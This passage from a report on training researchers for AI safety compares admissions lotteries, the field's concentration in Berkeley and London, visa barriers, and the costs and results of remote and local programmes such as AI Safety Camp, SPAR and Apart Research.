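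A lottery would give a clearer answer, because the two groups would differ only by chance. MATS could guarantee places to the 63 people mentors wanted most and draw lots among the other 126 for the remaining 63 places. The lottery could detect an effect of about 22 percentage points with one cohort, or about 13 with three cohorts of that size, which MATS could run in a year.

Kidd opposes randomising admissions. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and thinks each cohort is too valuable to weaken. Mentors volunteer their time, and the best want only the strongest fellows. The results that matter most, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take six to 18 months to appear.

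The delay is a real drawback, but the other objections are weaker if the lottery includes only candidates a mentor has already agreed to take. If those candidates are nearly equal, choosing among them at random loses little. The analysis of MATS data describes fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork", though it covered only applications, and mentors also see work tests and interviews. A mentor who strongly prefers one candidate could take that person without a draw.

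Another objection is that the marginal fellow may not matter much. An organiser at ML4Good said it runs its programme mainly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A lottery among borderline candidates would not measure the programme's effect on those three. The evaluation specialist replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme, so attending may change their careers least. Neither the organiser nor the specialist has data, but an estimate for borderline candidates would still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

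Neither method would show whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled a fellow's job. To find that out, programmes would have to ask employers. When an organisation hires a former fellow, the programme could ask the hiring manager who else reached the final round and what the organisation would have done if the fellow hadn't applied.

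## Why the field gathers in Berkeley and London, and what that costs newcomers

MATS and Astra bring fellows to Berkeley, and LASR Labs, Pivotal and ARENA bring theirs to London, so these programmes can only choose among people who are able to come. Most of the jobs that might follow are in or near the same two cities. Each city is a hub, a place with enough organisations, shared offices and events for people to meet and change jobs without moving. Newcomers who live elsewhere have to move or look for a fellowship or job outside the hubs.

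### Where the jobs are

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety jobs by city, but a rough one can be made from the 2025 list of organisations behind the estimate of about 600 technical researchers. The list includes the number of staff at each organisation but not where they work, so the first row of the table below counts everyone at their organisation's main office. Organisations that work remotely or have no obvious main office count as elsewhere. Without closed organisations and one duplicate entry, the list totals 614 people, slightly more than the 604 in another copy.

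Advertised jobs are a second check on where the field gathers. A commenter on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, an undated forum discussion, filtered the safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board by city and found 61 of 112 in San Francisco and 16 in London. *Jobs*, a board that mixes AI safety with other charitable work, listed about 20 technical safety openings, including training places, posted between 20 February and 6 March 2026. *AI Engineering* (2026) gives a commercial job board's own count of AI jobs in general for comparison.

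| What is counted | Bay Area | London | Elsewhere or remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of technical safety organisations, 2025 (614) | 45% | 20% | 36% |
| Safety and policy jobs on 80,000 Hours, undated (112) | 54% | 14% | 31% |
| Technical safety openings, early 2026 (20) | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| AI jobs in general, April 2026 (4,931) | 48% | 6% | 46% |

The staff figures are rough. They place all 30 of Google DeepMind's people in London, though some work in California, and counting half of them there instead would shift the shares by two or three percentage points. The list also undercounts the large AI companies, most of which are in the Bay Area, so the Bay Area's true share is probably higher.

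On these figures, the Bay Area's share of safety work is roughly in line with its share of AI work generally, but London's share of safety jobs is two to four times its share of AI jobs. Two employers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, account for 80 of the 120 people counted in London.

Junior jobs may be more spread out than senior ones. Of the six Bay Area openings on the *Jobs* board, five required five to nine years of experience and none was open to beginners. Five of the nine openings elsewhere were open to entry-level applicants, including university posts in Bonn, Potsdam and Stuttgart and two fellowships in Chicago. Twenty openings over two weeks is a small sample, but it suggests that some people could start outside the hubs and move later.

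A much better count should be possible, because the 80,000 Hours job board records the city of each job. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) sorts three years of postings from 80,000 Hours by skill and employer, but not by place.

### How the two hubs grew

Berkeley had a community worried about AI before it had many jobs in AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI, began in Atlanta in 2000 and later moved to the Bay Area, apparently to be nearer its donors. LessWrong, the online forum where much early alignment work appeared, was later based in Berkeley. Several leading AI companies were also nearby, so new safety groups had good reason to open there. In one survey of effective altruists, whose movement has supplied many of the field's recruits, 162 people lived in the Bay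 Area and 134 in London, more than in any other city.

Shared offices then brought small organisations together. Constellation runs Astra and the Generator Residency, helps new organisations start, and pays visiting researchers to work at its Berkeley centre for three to six months. The centre has more than 300 visitors a week, according to a copy of the Astra advert on Granted AI, a funding directory. FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023 and soon had about 30 members, mostly from four organisations. By December, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it housed the research non-profit FAR.AI, which runs it, along with MATS, the forecasting group AI Impacts and several independent researchers. Over 40 people worked there according to a later job advert, *Co-working Space Manager*.

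London's hub grew around DeepMind, founded there in 2010, and then around the British government's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023. The institute had 215 of the 386 jobs Żurek found at public institutions worldwide. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office in September 2023 that soon housed Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, ARENA and the MATS extension.

In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, founders Fox, Brozowski and colleagues said they chose London because it was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and because researchers and policymakers there were within half an hour of each other. They also thought it had many capable people who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California. London's hub is therefore partly a response to the difficulties that the field's concentration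 in Berkeley created for such people.

Grant funding has helped keep these offices open. LISA put the basic cost of an office for 120 researchers, including its own staff, at $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 each. Subsidised desks for independent researchers and new organisations would have raised the total to $2.28 million. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant to LISA of £1,268,000, about $1.65 million.

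### What people gain from being close

Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, told Constellation that every lunch there leads to rich discussions about the future of AI. Fox and colleagues gave more practical examples of what an ordinary office can't offer, such as help installing a piece of software or ten minutes with a colleague who will try to find the flaw in a new idea. Some conversations about dangerous capabilities are also unsuitable for an office full of strangers.

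A large office makes such meetings more likely because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. An office of 120 people contains 7,140 pairs. Six offices of 20 contain 1,140 in total, so splitting the group removes 84% of the pairs who might meet by chance. But most of those pairs would have nothing useful to tell each other, and people who know whom they need can arrange a call.

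Newcomers often don't know whose help they need. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, the engineer Joseph Miller says he was able to question Arthur Conmy, who had written a paper Miller was studying for a follow-up project. Miller also had useful conversations with the researcher Hoagy Cunningham about auto-encoders, a tool for breaking models' internals into parts. Beginners can ask half-formed questions more easily in person than by email.

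Proximity also helps people get references and jobs, because people who share an office see one another's work without arranging a work trial. Henry Sleight of MATS reports in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that one MATS participant took a job with an organisation in the building and several others began projects with members they hadn't worked closely with before. Someone whose employer closes or whose grant ends can look for the next job without moving.

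These accounts come from pages meant to attract members and donors, and Sleight was one of LISA's advisers. They show that useful meetings happen, but not how many would have happened anyway.

### Evidence from inventors and software engineers

Better evidence comes from other fields. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, studied prolific American inventors in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021). The ten largest cities for computer science held 70% of its inventors. Productive people might choose to live in such places, so Moretti used patents from 1971 to 2007 to compare the same inventors before and after they moved. Their output rose after a move to a larger cluster and had not been rising beforehand. The effect was modest, with about 5% more patents per inventor in a cluster twice as large.

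Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline cut the number of inventors roughly in half after 1996. Inventors there who worked for other firms, outside photography, became about 21% less productive than similar inventors elsewhere. The general estimate would predict a fall of only 4 or 5%. Losing the largest employer probably hurts a city in ways largely unrelated to the number of inventors, so the smaller figure seems the safer estimate of how concentration affects productivity.

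Moretti estimated that spreading inventors evenly across cities would reduce the country's patents by about 11%. The estimate is based on experienced inventors who already had many patents, and AI safety has no measure comparable to a patent count. Waldinger, by contrast, found that established German scientists did just as well after their departments declined. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that senior researchers benefit from a cluster but could manage without it.

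Junior people seem to gain more from working near colleagues. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams sat together in one building and others were split between the two. The company's software kept the comments engineers wrote on one another's code, so the economists had a record of feedback.

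While the offices were open, engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22% more comments than those with teammates in the other building. Most of the gap disappeared when the pandemic sent everyone home, which suggests that it came from sitting together rather than from some teams being more talkative. The comments were written online in both periods, so being in the same building apparently encouraged people to give feedback even online.

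Senior engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, presumably because they spent more time helping. People who sat together also got smaller pay rises at first and larger ones later, as one would expect if they were learning at the expense of immediate output. If alignment works the same way, moving newcomers to Berkeley will get them a larger share of senior researchers' time without increasing the total. That helps train newcomers but leaves the seniors less time for their own research.

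The buildings in this study were a few minutes' walk apart, so its results support sharing a building with one's own team more than sharing a city with the whole field. A trainee could get the same benefit by sitting beside an experienced colleague in Nairobi, but would not get it by working from a rented room in Berkeley.

### People who cannot move

A job seeker started the forum discussion about jobs outside the hubs after finding that the vast majority of alignment positions would mean moving to the Bay Area or London, which they weren't keen to do. Some employers were flexible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, preferred its summer fellows to work from the office but had taken one fully remote fellow the year before.

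A proponent of more hubs argues that having to move to one is hardest for people in mid-career. A student can leave for California after graduation, but somebody with a mortgage, a partner's job and children at school often can't, however much they care about the work. If so, concentration adds to the shortage of experienced people, because those who have managed for 15 years are the most likely to have settled somewhere. Possible founders who can't move may likewise have a good idea but no colleagues nearby who take it seriously.

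A short fellowship is a smaller commitment than a permanent move, but it can be more expensive for a settled person than for a student. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* runs in person for five months, and its 2026 call offered a stipend of $8,400 a month, or $42,000 in all. A graduate with no other home could live on that. Someone with a house elsewhere might plausibly pay $3,000 a month for it and another $2,500 for a room or small flat in Berkeley, leaving $2,900 before tax for everything else. MATS provides housing, which removes part of this problem but doesn't help with childcare or a partner's job.

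After the fellowship, people pay local rents from whatever they earn next. Average private rents in London were over £2,200 a month in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. People on a salary from a large AI company can afford that, but it is hard to pay from a small grant, so high rents are most difficult for independent researchers and people between programmes.

Moving doesn't guarantee a place in the offices. Fox and colleagues planned to admit as long-term residents mostly people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. LISA charges residents at varying rates and invites those who can't pay to apply anyway, so lacking a record may be a bigger obstacle than the fee. Newcomers who move at their own expense, hoping to build a record by meeting people, may find that they need one to be admitted.

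### Visas

LISA has cited Britain's more favourable immigration rules as one reason that MATS and other programmes ran cohorts in London. Visa rules have therefore influenced where the field's training takes place, as well as who can attend. These rules change often, so the details below include dates.

In the United States, most foreign graduates hired into research jobs need an H-1B visa, which the employer has to petition for. Ordinary employers enter a lottery for 85,000 new visas a year, while universities and some research non-profits are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 a proclamation by President Trump added a $100,000 fee to new petitions. The next month the immigration service said the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from another status, such as foreign students at American universities. That December a federal judge in Washington upheld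 the fee against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, and other lawsuits continued. The proclamation was due to lapse on 21 September 2026 unless the president extended it, so an employer should check whether the fee still applies before making an offer.

Anthropic could afford the $100,000 fee, which is about 20% to 29% of the annual salary it advertised for alignment researchers. For a small non-profit, the same money would pay for about ten years of one researcher's place in an office like LISA's. The exemption also favours newcomers who have already come to America as students over equally good ones applying from abroad.

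The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, avoids the H-1B lottery and fee, but applicants have to show an exceptional record, which newcomers rarely have. Fellows who come for a few months usually aren't employees, so the H-1B rules matter to them mainly when they look for a job afterwards. The J-1 exchange visa suits some research placements but requires an approved sponsor. For its January 2026 cohort, *Astra Fellowship* promised international applicants visa support without saying what kind.

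Britain has more routes for people early in their careers. An ordinary Skilled Worker visa requires a licensed employer and, since July 2025, usually a salary of at least £41,700. The Global Talent visa requires no job offer, but most applicants need a recognised body to endorse them as a leader or potential leader. Recent graduates of certain top foreign universities can get a High Potential Individual visa for two years, or three with a doctorate, and look for work after they arrive. This could suit someone between a fellowship and a first job, but when the route opened in 2022, the list of eligible universities included none in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

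### Applicants from Africa, Asia and Latin America

These applicants face most of the other barriers at once. They live further from the offices, fewer know someone whose reference employers will recognise, and their passports make short visits difficult. In December 2025 the United States extended its entry restrictions to more countries, and from January 2026 it suspended new student, exchange and ordinary visitor visas for most Nigerians, among others. A fellowship in Berkeley could accept an applicant affected by these restrictions and be unable to bring them over.

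Interest in the field extends well beyond the hubs. Robertson, of the directory AISafety.com, has mapped more than 100 AI safety groups that meet in person around the world. A group in a city without AI safety employers can teach and encourage people, but members who want to do the work full time mostly have to move or find remote work.

Published accounts by applicants are scarce. In the comments on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, one reader objected that discussions of talent are usually about people in the United States and Britain, where most fellowships and jobs are. The reader added that the few openings for applicants worldwide were for technical people, and asked what others with something to contribute were supposed to do when so many opportunities were closed to them. Policy work is even more tied to location. Żurek notes that people who work on American policy generally have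 to spend much of their time in Washington, that European work is mostly in Brussels, and that some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

One comment can't show how common this experience is, or whether people with the same skills would have been accepted if they had lived in London. Programmes could partly answer this from their own application forms by comparing acceptance rates by country among applicants with similar work-test scores. A gap would suggest that location, references or familiarity affects acceptance as well as skill. None of the large fellowships appears to have published this comparison.

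### Whether a field in two cities thinks alike

Advocates of more hubs also worry that people who live and work together will come to share the same assumptions. They argue that the Bay Area and London already have recognisably different priorities, and that debate between researchers in the two places improves the work of both, so more cities should produce more independent ideas.

The claim that hubs make research less varied is untested. Nobody has compared the variety of research done inside and outside the hubs, which would be hard because people outside them read the same forums and often have mentors inside them. Berkeley and London are also less separate than people making this claim imply. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who direct MATS, helped found LISA and joined its board. LISA has drawn on MATS's experience of selecting mentors when it admits researchers, and Open Philanthropy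 has funded both organisations. If the same people choose who gets desks and grants, opening an office in a third city may add less variety than expected.

The same advocate lists several objections to new hubs. A good office takes a lot of time to set up, and the people who could do it have other valuable work. It is also expensive, although LISA's $10,000 a year per researcher is small compared with a salary. A local community has trouble growing without an office, but there is little reason to open one before the community exists.

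The remaining objection to opening an office elsewhere is that concentration may be so useful that drawing people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington does more harm than good. This harm is possible only if the office keeps people at home who would otherwise have gone to Berkeley and done better work there. If the people who use it would never have moved, neither they nor the existing hubs lose anything.

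### Counting the people lost

Many jobs and fellowships require people to be there in person, and some people have described turning away for that reason. Nobody seems to have counted them.

Counting declined offers would miss most people who can't move, because they have little reason to spend 20 hours on an application. For summer 2026, MATS appears to have made 126 offers and ended up with 120 fellows, so at most a handful of people can have won a place but been unable to come. A survey would have to reach people before they apply, for example through the local groups on Robertson's map or the thousands of people who have taken BlueDot's online courses. Its questions could cover whether they had considered a full-time job or fellowship in the field, whether they had applied, and what had stopped them. Some people who blame location would have been rejected anyway, so the survey would also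 need a measure of skill, such as a short work test.

If Moretti's estimate held for this field, researchers spread evenly across cities would be 11% less productive, and the field would need about 12% more of them to get the same amount done. For a field of 600 people, that is roughly 75 more researchers. Concentration would therefore reduce the field's total output if it kept out more than about 75 people who were as good as those already working and whom somebody could supervise and pay.

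The comparison is rough because nobody proposes to scatter the field evenly and beginners probably lose more than 11% when they work far from experienced colleagues. But thousands of people apply to a single large fellowship, so a survey could plausibly find 75. It would be harder to show that those 75 were good enough, or that there were supervisors and salaries for them.

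## Remote programmes and offices in other cities

People who can't move to Berkeley or London can still do a research project from home. AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Apart Research all train newcomers online, usually alongside a job or a degree. They reach far more people than the residential fellowships, partly because they pay participants little or nothing and accept less experienced mentors.

### AI Safety Camp

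AI Safety Camp began in 2018 with in-person events and moved online in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted its fourth edition. It now runs for three months each year, from January to April. Prospective leads write a project plan, and the organisers check whether it could plausibly reduce the risks from AI. Each lead then picks a team. For 2026, AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* listed 27 projects and asked everyone for ten hours of work a week, plus weekly meetings.

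Many project leads at AI Safety Camp are junior. The camp accepts as a lead anyone who is a year into a PhD or has completed a programme such as MATS or an earlier camp, and requires leads to spend at least ten hours a week on their project. The organisers don't expect leads to be mentors in the usual sense. They think leads make up for much of their inexperience by working on the problem with the team.

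AI Safety Camp had 130 participants on 26 projects in 2024. Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, reports 405 applications for the 32 projects in 2025. If teams still averaged five people including the lead, about a third of applicants got a place, compared with 6% at MATS.

AI Safety Camp is cheap to run. In early 2024 its organisers budgeted $58,000 for a basic online edition, or about $450 for each of 130 participants. Nearly all of it was four months' salary for two people. Stipends of $1,500 for every lead and $1,000 for every team member would raise the total to about $300,000 for 40 projects, or roughly $2,000 for each of 150 people. The camp has seldom had that much. Ellen, who helps to run it, asked for $300,000 for the 2026 edition and raised about $45,000 on the funding site Manifund. When money is short, stipends go first to leads and then to team members in low-income countries.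 For the twelfth edition, the camp put basic costs at up to $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

Ellen says alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations, and that projects started at the camp later received $1.4 million in grants. His list of positions contains 29 jobs and 16 founders, so the 43 probably includes most of the founders. The list covers every edition of the camp since 2018 but leaves out anyone the organisers have lost touch with. It also includes a job at OpenAI, although the organisers think working there does more harm than good.

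Some alumni give the camp a lot of credit. Lucius Bushnaq took part in the sixth edition and continued his project for two more years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research. He thinks that without the camp he would probably have taken at least a year longer to find a job in AI safety, and might never have found one. He has since donated to the camp, as have several others who praised it on the same page.

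### The evaluation by Arb Research

In early 2024 the consultancy Arb Research estimated what the camp costs for each researcher it adds to the field, a figure few programmes in the field have tried to estimate. Its evaluators surveyed former participants, looked up what they were doing, and judged that 5 to 10% would not have entered AI safety without the camp. They estimated the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per added researcher.

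The two ranges are consistent with a cost of about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. If the basic online camp, at $450 per participant, produced additional researchers at the same rate, each would cost only $4,500 to $9,000. The rate might be lower, though, as the organisers warned that the basic budget left them no time to support teams once projects had started.

The evaluation was not fully independent. The organisers paid Arb Research to do it, though they say they asked for an honest result and did not interfere. Sam Holton, who led the work, had no connection with the camp, but a colleague who helped him had taken part in early editions. Ellen also lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp, and counts two of Arb's founders as alumni.

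One grantmaker argued that evaluators seldom criticise a paying client in public, even on a one-off job, because they feel indebted and will need other clients. The organisers replied that they wanted to test their own beliefs and didn't have time to do a proper follow-up themselves.

Another critic objected to counting researchers, because a few people produce most of the valuable research and 20 added researchers could be worth a great deal or very little. He preferred to count what recent alumni went on to produce. As a start, he looked at the papers the camp listed as its own and found only two from 2022 or later, neither at a top conference. Defenders replied that the list had only eight papers in all, so the rate had not clearly fallen, and that it left out everything alumni published after the camp. Arb's records were also incomplete. They understated the camp's results by missing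 one team's later grant until a member reported it, but they may also have overstated them, because alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey.

The results of past camps may also be a poor guide to later ones. In 2022 many established researchers proposed projects, while later camps relied on leads few people in the field had heard of. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had been happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he liked only a small fraction of the leads and projects for a later one and recommended against funding it. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, replied that it deliberately accepts many kinds of project, so anyone reading the list will dislike most of them, and that a beginner learns more from a mediocre project than from none.

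Chris Leong, who took part in AI Safety Camp in 2020 and later led a project, partly agrees with the critics. He found both experiences very valuable, but thinks the camp should reject more projects because newcomers can't be expected to judge which ones matter. The camp has since said it will examine the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously.

### SPAR

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) started at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2023 with about a dozen projects. Its founders wrote in SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* that MATS set a very high bar for mentors. They thought graduate students and some MATS fellows could also guide teams of undergraduates well if they had good project ideas.

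SPAR is now remote and lasts three months. It asks mentees for 5 to 20 hours a week and accepts anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, many of whom have never done research. It asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week and typically looks for people with as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, though some have much more. In spring 2026, its mentors included people from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

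Kairos, a non-profit that started in 2024, later took over SPAR and expanded it quickly. The figures below come from Kairos itself, in its job advert *Head of SPAR* and its announcement of a large grant.

| Round | Projects | Mentees | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 80 | 309 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 130+ | 400+ | 2,400 |
| Autumn 2026 | – | over 500 expected | 6,000 |

In spring 2026 there were about three mentees for each mentor. At that ratio, a mentor who gave two hours a week had 40 minutes per mentee, and one who gave ten had more than three hours. The median MATS fellow reported getting two hours a week. Kairos found dozens of extra mentors within half a year, which suggests that people able to guide a beginner's project are easier to find than the senior researchers MATS looks for. It is less clear how well they guide these projects. Kairos plans to hire research managers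 to support newer and less experienced mentors.

Applications more than doubled between the last two rounds while places grew by perhaps a quarter, so the acceptance rate has probably fallen from about 17% to 8 or 9%. Kairos says that many of the new applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has risen too. Competition varies a lot between projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications.

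SPAR's mentees work for free. Kairos is considering stipends for them and their mentors, along with a third round each year. It doesn't seem to have published a cost per mentee, but this must have been low, because Kairos had only three staff in total in January 2026. If each cost $200,000 a year and spent six months working only on SPAR, their work would have cost $750 for each of 400 mentees, not counting computing. The cost will probably rise, because Kairos has since received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes and intends to spend more on SPAR's staff and computing.

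Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case by hand. Kairos has trained over 1,000 people, so about 8% have such jobs, though many of the others are still students. It gives no separate figure for SPAR. It also believes that the most promising participants, roughly the top tenth at SPAR, now start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, since more people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. Kairos admits that it can't precisely define the most promising group, and that group's progress doesn't show how long most newcomers take.

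### Apart Research

Apart Research asks for much less at the start: anyone can join one of its weekend research sprints, in which teams have 48 hours to produce a report on a set theme. Apart invites the best teams to its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks developing their report's idea into a research proposal. The strongest continue to a remote fellowship of four to six months and try to write a conference paper.

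This works like a series of increasingly demanding work trials. It gives people without references a chance to show what they can do, and someone with a job and a family can spare a weekend. Apart Research estimates that 30 to 40% of sprint participants are mid-career technical people, who find it hardest to move.

JaimeRV (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, gives the numbers and costs of each stage.

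| Stage | People so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend sprint | 5,000+ in 45 events | About $12,500 per event, or $42 each for 300 people |
| Studio | 45 since December 2024 | About $1,000 each |
| Fellowship | 105 | About $5,000 each |

These costs are mainly for Apart's staff. Partners also provide free computing for the Studio and the fellowship, worth about as much again. JaimeRV reports 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. One of the papers, which describes a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, was among the roughly 1.8% of submissions that a leading machine learning conference picked for a talk. Remote beginners can evidently produce good research, at least occasionally.

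Thirty placements is a small number for a programme that has reached 5,000 people. At the costs above, all of Apart's sprints, Studio places and fellowships would have cost about $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement. This figure is rough because earlier events may have been cheaper, and it isn't comparable with Arb's estimate, which left out people who would have entered the field anyway. Apart acknowledges that most people will go no further than the first or second stage, and it considers early exits a good use of limited support.

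Individual accounts are more encouraging. Luke Marks, who later became a research fellow at Anthropic, thinks the fellowship saved him one and a half to two years. Another participant joined METR largely because of a sprint project. Apart Research said in an early funding request that participants reported being 9.15 percentage points more likely to work on AI safety after a sprint, but answers given at the end of an exciting weekend are weak evidence of what people do later.

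### Whether remote programmes feed the hubs

Some people use remote training to get into a residential fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* records 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS and nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS. These 22 moves equal about a tenth of the 218 MATS profiles in the data. The true share is probably higher, because people often leave junior programmes off LinkedIn.

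The published figures don't show which programme came first. Across all programmes, 33 MATS fellows had done another fellowship before MATS and 15 did one afterwards. If the 22 moves split in the same proportion, about 15 went from a remote programme to MATS. Some of the other moves may have been by MATS fellows who joined SPAR as mentors or led a project at the camp, since both programmes recruit them.

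Few participants in remote programmes go on to MATS, although those who do make up a noticeable part of its intake. More than 800 people had been through SPAR by autumn 2025, and the 13 recorded moves to MATS equal less than 2% of that number.

Others go straight to a job. One SPAR mentee received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the programme and started as it ended. Kairos says many of the 80 people it identified had done only its own programmes, which also include university groups and in-person workshops. Remote training can therefore replace a residential fellowship for some people. But a mentee in Nairobi who gets a job may still have to move to London for it, so remote training may not replace the hubs. The autumn 2025 mentees came from 55 countries, so Kairos could learn a lot by asking the 80 where they lived before and after.

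### What research on remote work suggests

Two large studies of other fields suggest that distance harms some parts of research more than others. In a 2023 study, Lin, Frey and Wu compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. They counted a paper as a breakthrough if later work tended to cite it without citing the older research it drew on. In every field, period and team size, dispersed teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs.

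In the same study, researchers in different cities mostly worked together on late, technical tasks, such as analysing data, and less often on conceiving the idea or designing the research. This doesn't prove that distance caused the difference, because scientists may look for distant partners when they already have an idea and need a specialist to carry it out.

Brucks and Levav avoided this problem in 2022 by assigning people at random. They put 602 people into pairs, some in the same room and some on a video call, and gave them five minutes to invent uses for a simple product. Pairs in the same room had about 17 ideas on average, and pairs on video had about 15. Video pairs also had fewer ideas that judges considered creative, but they were no worse at picking their best idea. An experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries gave similar results. Eye-tracking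 showed that people on video stared at the screen and looked around the room less, which seems to have narrowed their thinking and left them with fewer ideas.

Inventing uses for a household object is very different from choosing an alignment project, and a difference of two ideas is small. Still, both studies point to the early, conceptual part of research, which newcomers already find hardest to learn. Remote trainees probably lose little when they write code or run experiments, but they may lose more when they try to come up with a research question together. AI Safety Camp avoids much of this problem by having the lead choose the question before the team forms, but team members then get little practice in choosing one.

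A remote mentor could work around the problem by having trainees list ideas alone and using the call to choose among them, since the video pairs were good at choosing. The extra feedback that the software engineers got from sitting near their team would be harder to replace.

The field has limited experience with different formats. AI Safety Camp held its third edition in a Spanish hotel and moved its fourth online at short notice. Ellen considers these the two weakest editions, and says that he was burned out during the third and that the pandemic disrupted the fourth. The organisers' condition may have mattered more than whether people met in person.

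### Offices and programmes in other cities

A local programme lets people meet without moving. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge as smaller centres with a shared office that is dedicated to AI safety or friendly to it. Such an office can house new organisations, independent researchers, students and remote employees, and host local groups' events. The post suggests Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as further candidates because they already have many technology workers. One reader thought Seattle should wait until its community had more momentum.

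The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship is an example of a programme for people who stay in their own city. Its 2026 edition lasted ten weeks, seven of them partly in person. Fellows met every Saturday from 10am to 6pm for a discussion, a talk, lunch, half an hour with a mentor or research manager, and three hours of project work. They could also come in on one weekday. The fellowship provided a desk, lunch and computing resources, but no stipend or accommodation. This suits people with a job in the city and rules out most people from elsewhere. The fellowship could pay for flights within Australia and New Zealand for its best candidates.

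The first in-person group had five fellows. Three now work in AI safety, and a fourth co-founded an organisation concerned with existential risk before moving on. The organisers then ran an online edition, which they judged much less effective, although several of its participants also work in the field now. It is rare for the same organisers to try both formats, but the groups were small and they were judging their own programme. They also warn that the results don't show whether the fellowship caused these outcomes, and that getting into the field has become harder since. They don't say how many of the three found work in Sydney.

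ERA had 24 fellows in Cambridge in summer 2026, and its published biographies suggest that only about four had recently studied in the city. Others came from universities or jobs in India, Iran, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. ERA gives people another place to go, which helps those who can get a British visa but not an American one, but most still have to travel. Many also move on to another fellowship, and Clay found 13 moves between ERA and the governance fellowship GovAI.

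Singapore has an office, and its government also pays for training abroad. Singapore's AI Safety Institute fully funds one of ERA's 2026 fellows, a Singaporean engineering student at Cambridge. This funding builds expertise for Singapore only if people like him return or keep working with colleagues there.

The ten-person fellowship in Cape Town accepted about 1% of applicants, so around 1,000 people must have applied, more per place than at MATS. The number of fellows who later found safety work without leaving South Africa would be a better test of local training than the number of applicants, since a city with few employers can easily end up training people for jobs in London.

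Travelling bootcamps reach other cities more cheaply than permanent offices do. ML4Good provides free teaching, meals and accommodation at its camps in Britain and France, but asks participants to pay for their own travel. It planned to add a camp in East Asia in 2026.

### Comparing remote, local and residential training

The table puts the figures side by side, with a dash where no comparable one is available.

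| Programme | Format | Cost per participant | Guidance | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Online, part-time, 3 months | $450, or about $2,000 with stipends | Lead works 10+ hours a week with a team of about five | 5 to 10% added to the field, by Arb's estimate |
| SPAR | Online, part-time, 3 months | – | 2 to 10 hours a week for about three mentees | About 80 jobs after any Kairos programme |
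| Apart Research | Online, from a weekend to 6 months | $42 to $5,000, depending on the stage | – | 30 placements |
| Sydney fellowship | Local, part-time, 10 weeks | – | Half an hour a week | 3 of 5 in the first group work in AI safety |
| ERA | Residential, full-time | – | – | 17 of 84 in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards |
| MATS | Residential, full-time, 10 weeks | About $30,000 before housing, meals, travel and staff | Median of 2 hours a week per fellow | 78% of alumni who replied work on alignment |

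The MATS cost is based on its autumn 2026 terms and a fellow who uses the whole computing budget. On these figures, MATS spends at least 15 times as much per person as the camp does with stipends, and over 60 times as much as the camp does without them. One person who had done both guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper.

The results are much harder to compare. MATS picks people who are nearly ready for a job, while most SPAR mentees and camp participants are trying research for the first time, so we should expect far fewer of them to have jobs a year later. The mentors also differ. A second-year PhD student is easier to get an hour with than a senior researcher at Anthropic, but can probably teach less in that hour about which problems matter.

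Arb's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 also covers only part of the cost of training a researcher. If half of the people the camp added went on to need a $30,000 fellowship, the average cost would rise by $15,000, to between $27,000 and $45,000. Those people would also need senior mentors, whom the camp had managed without.

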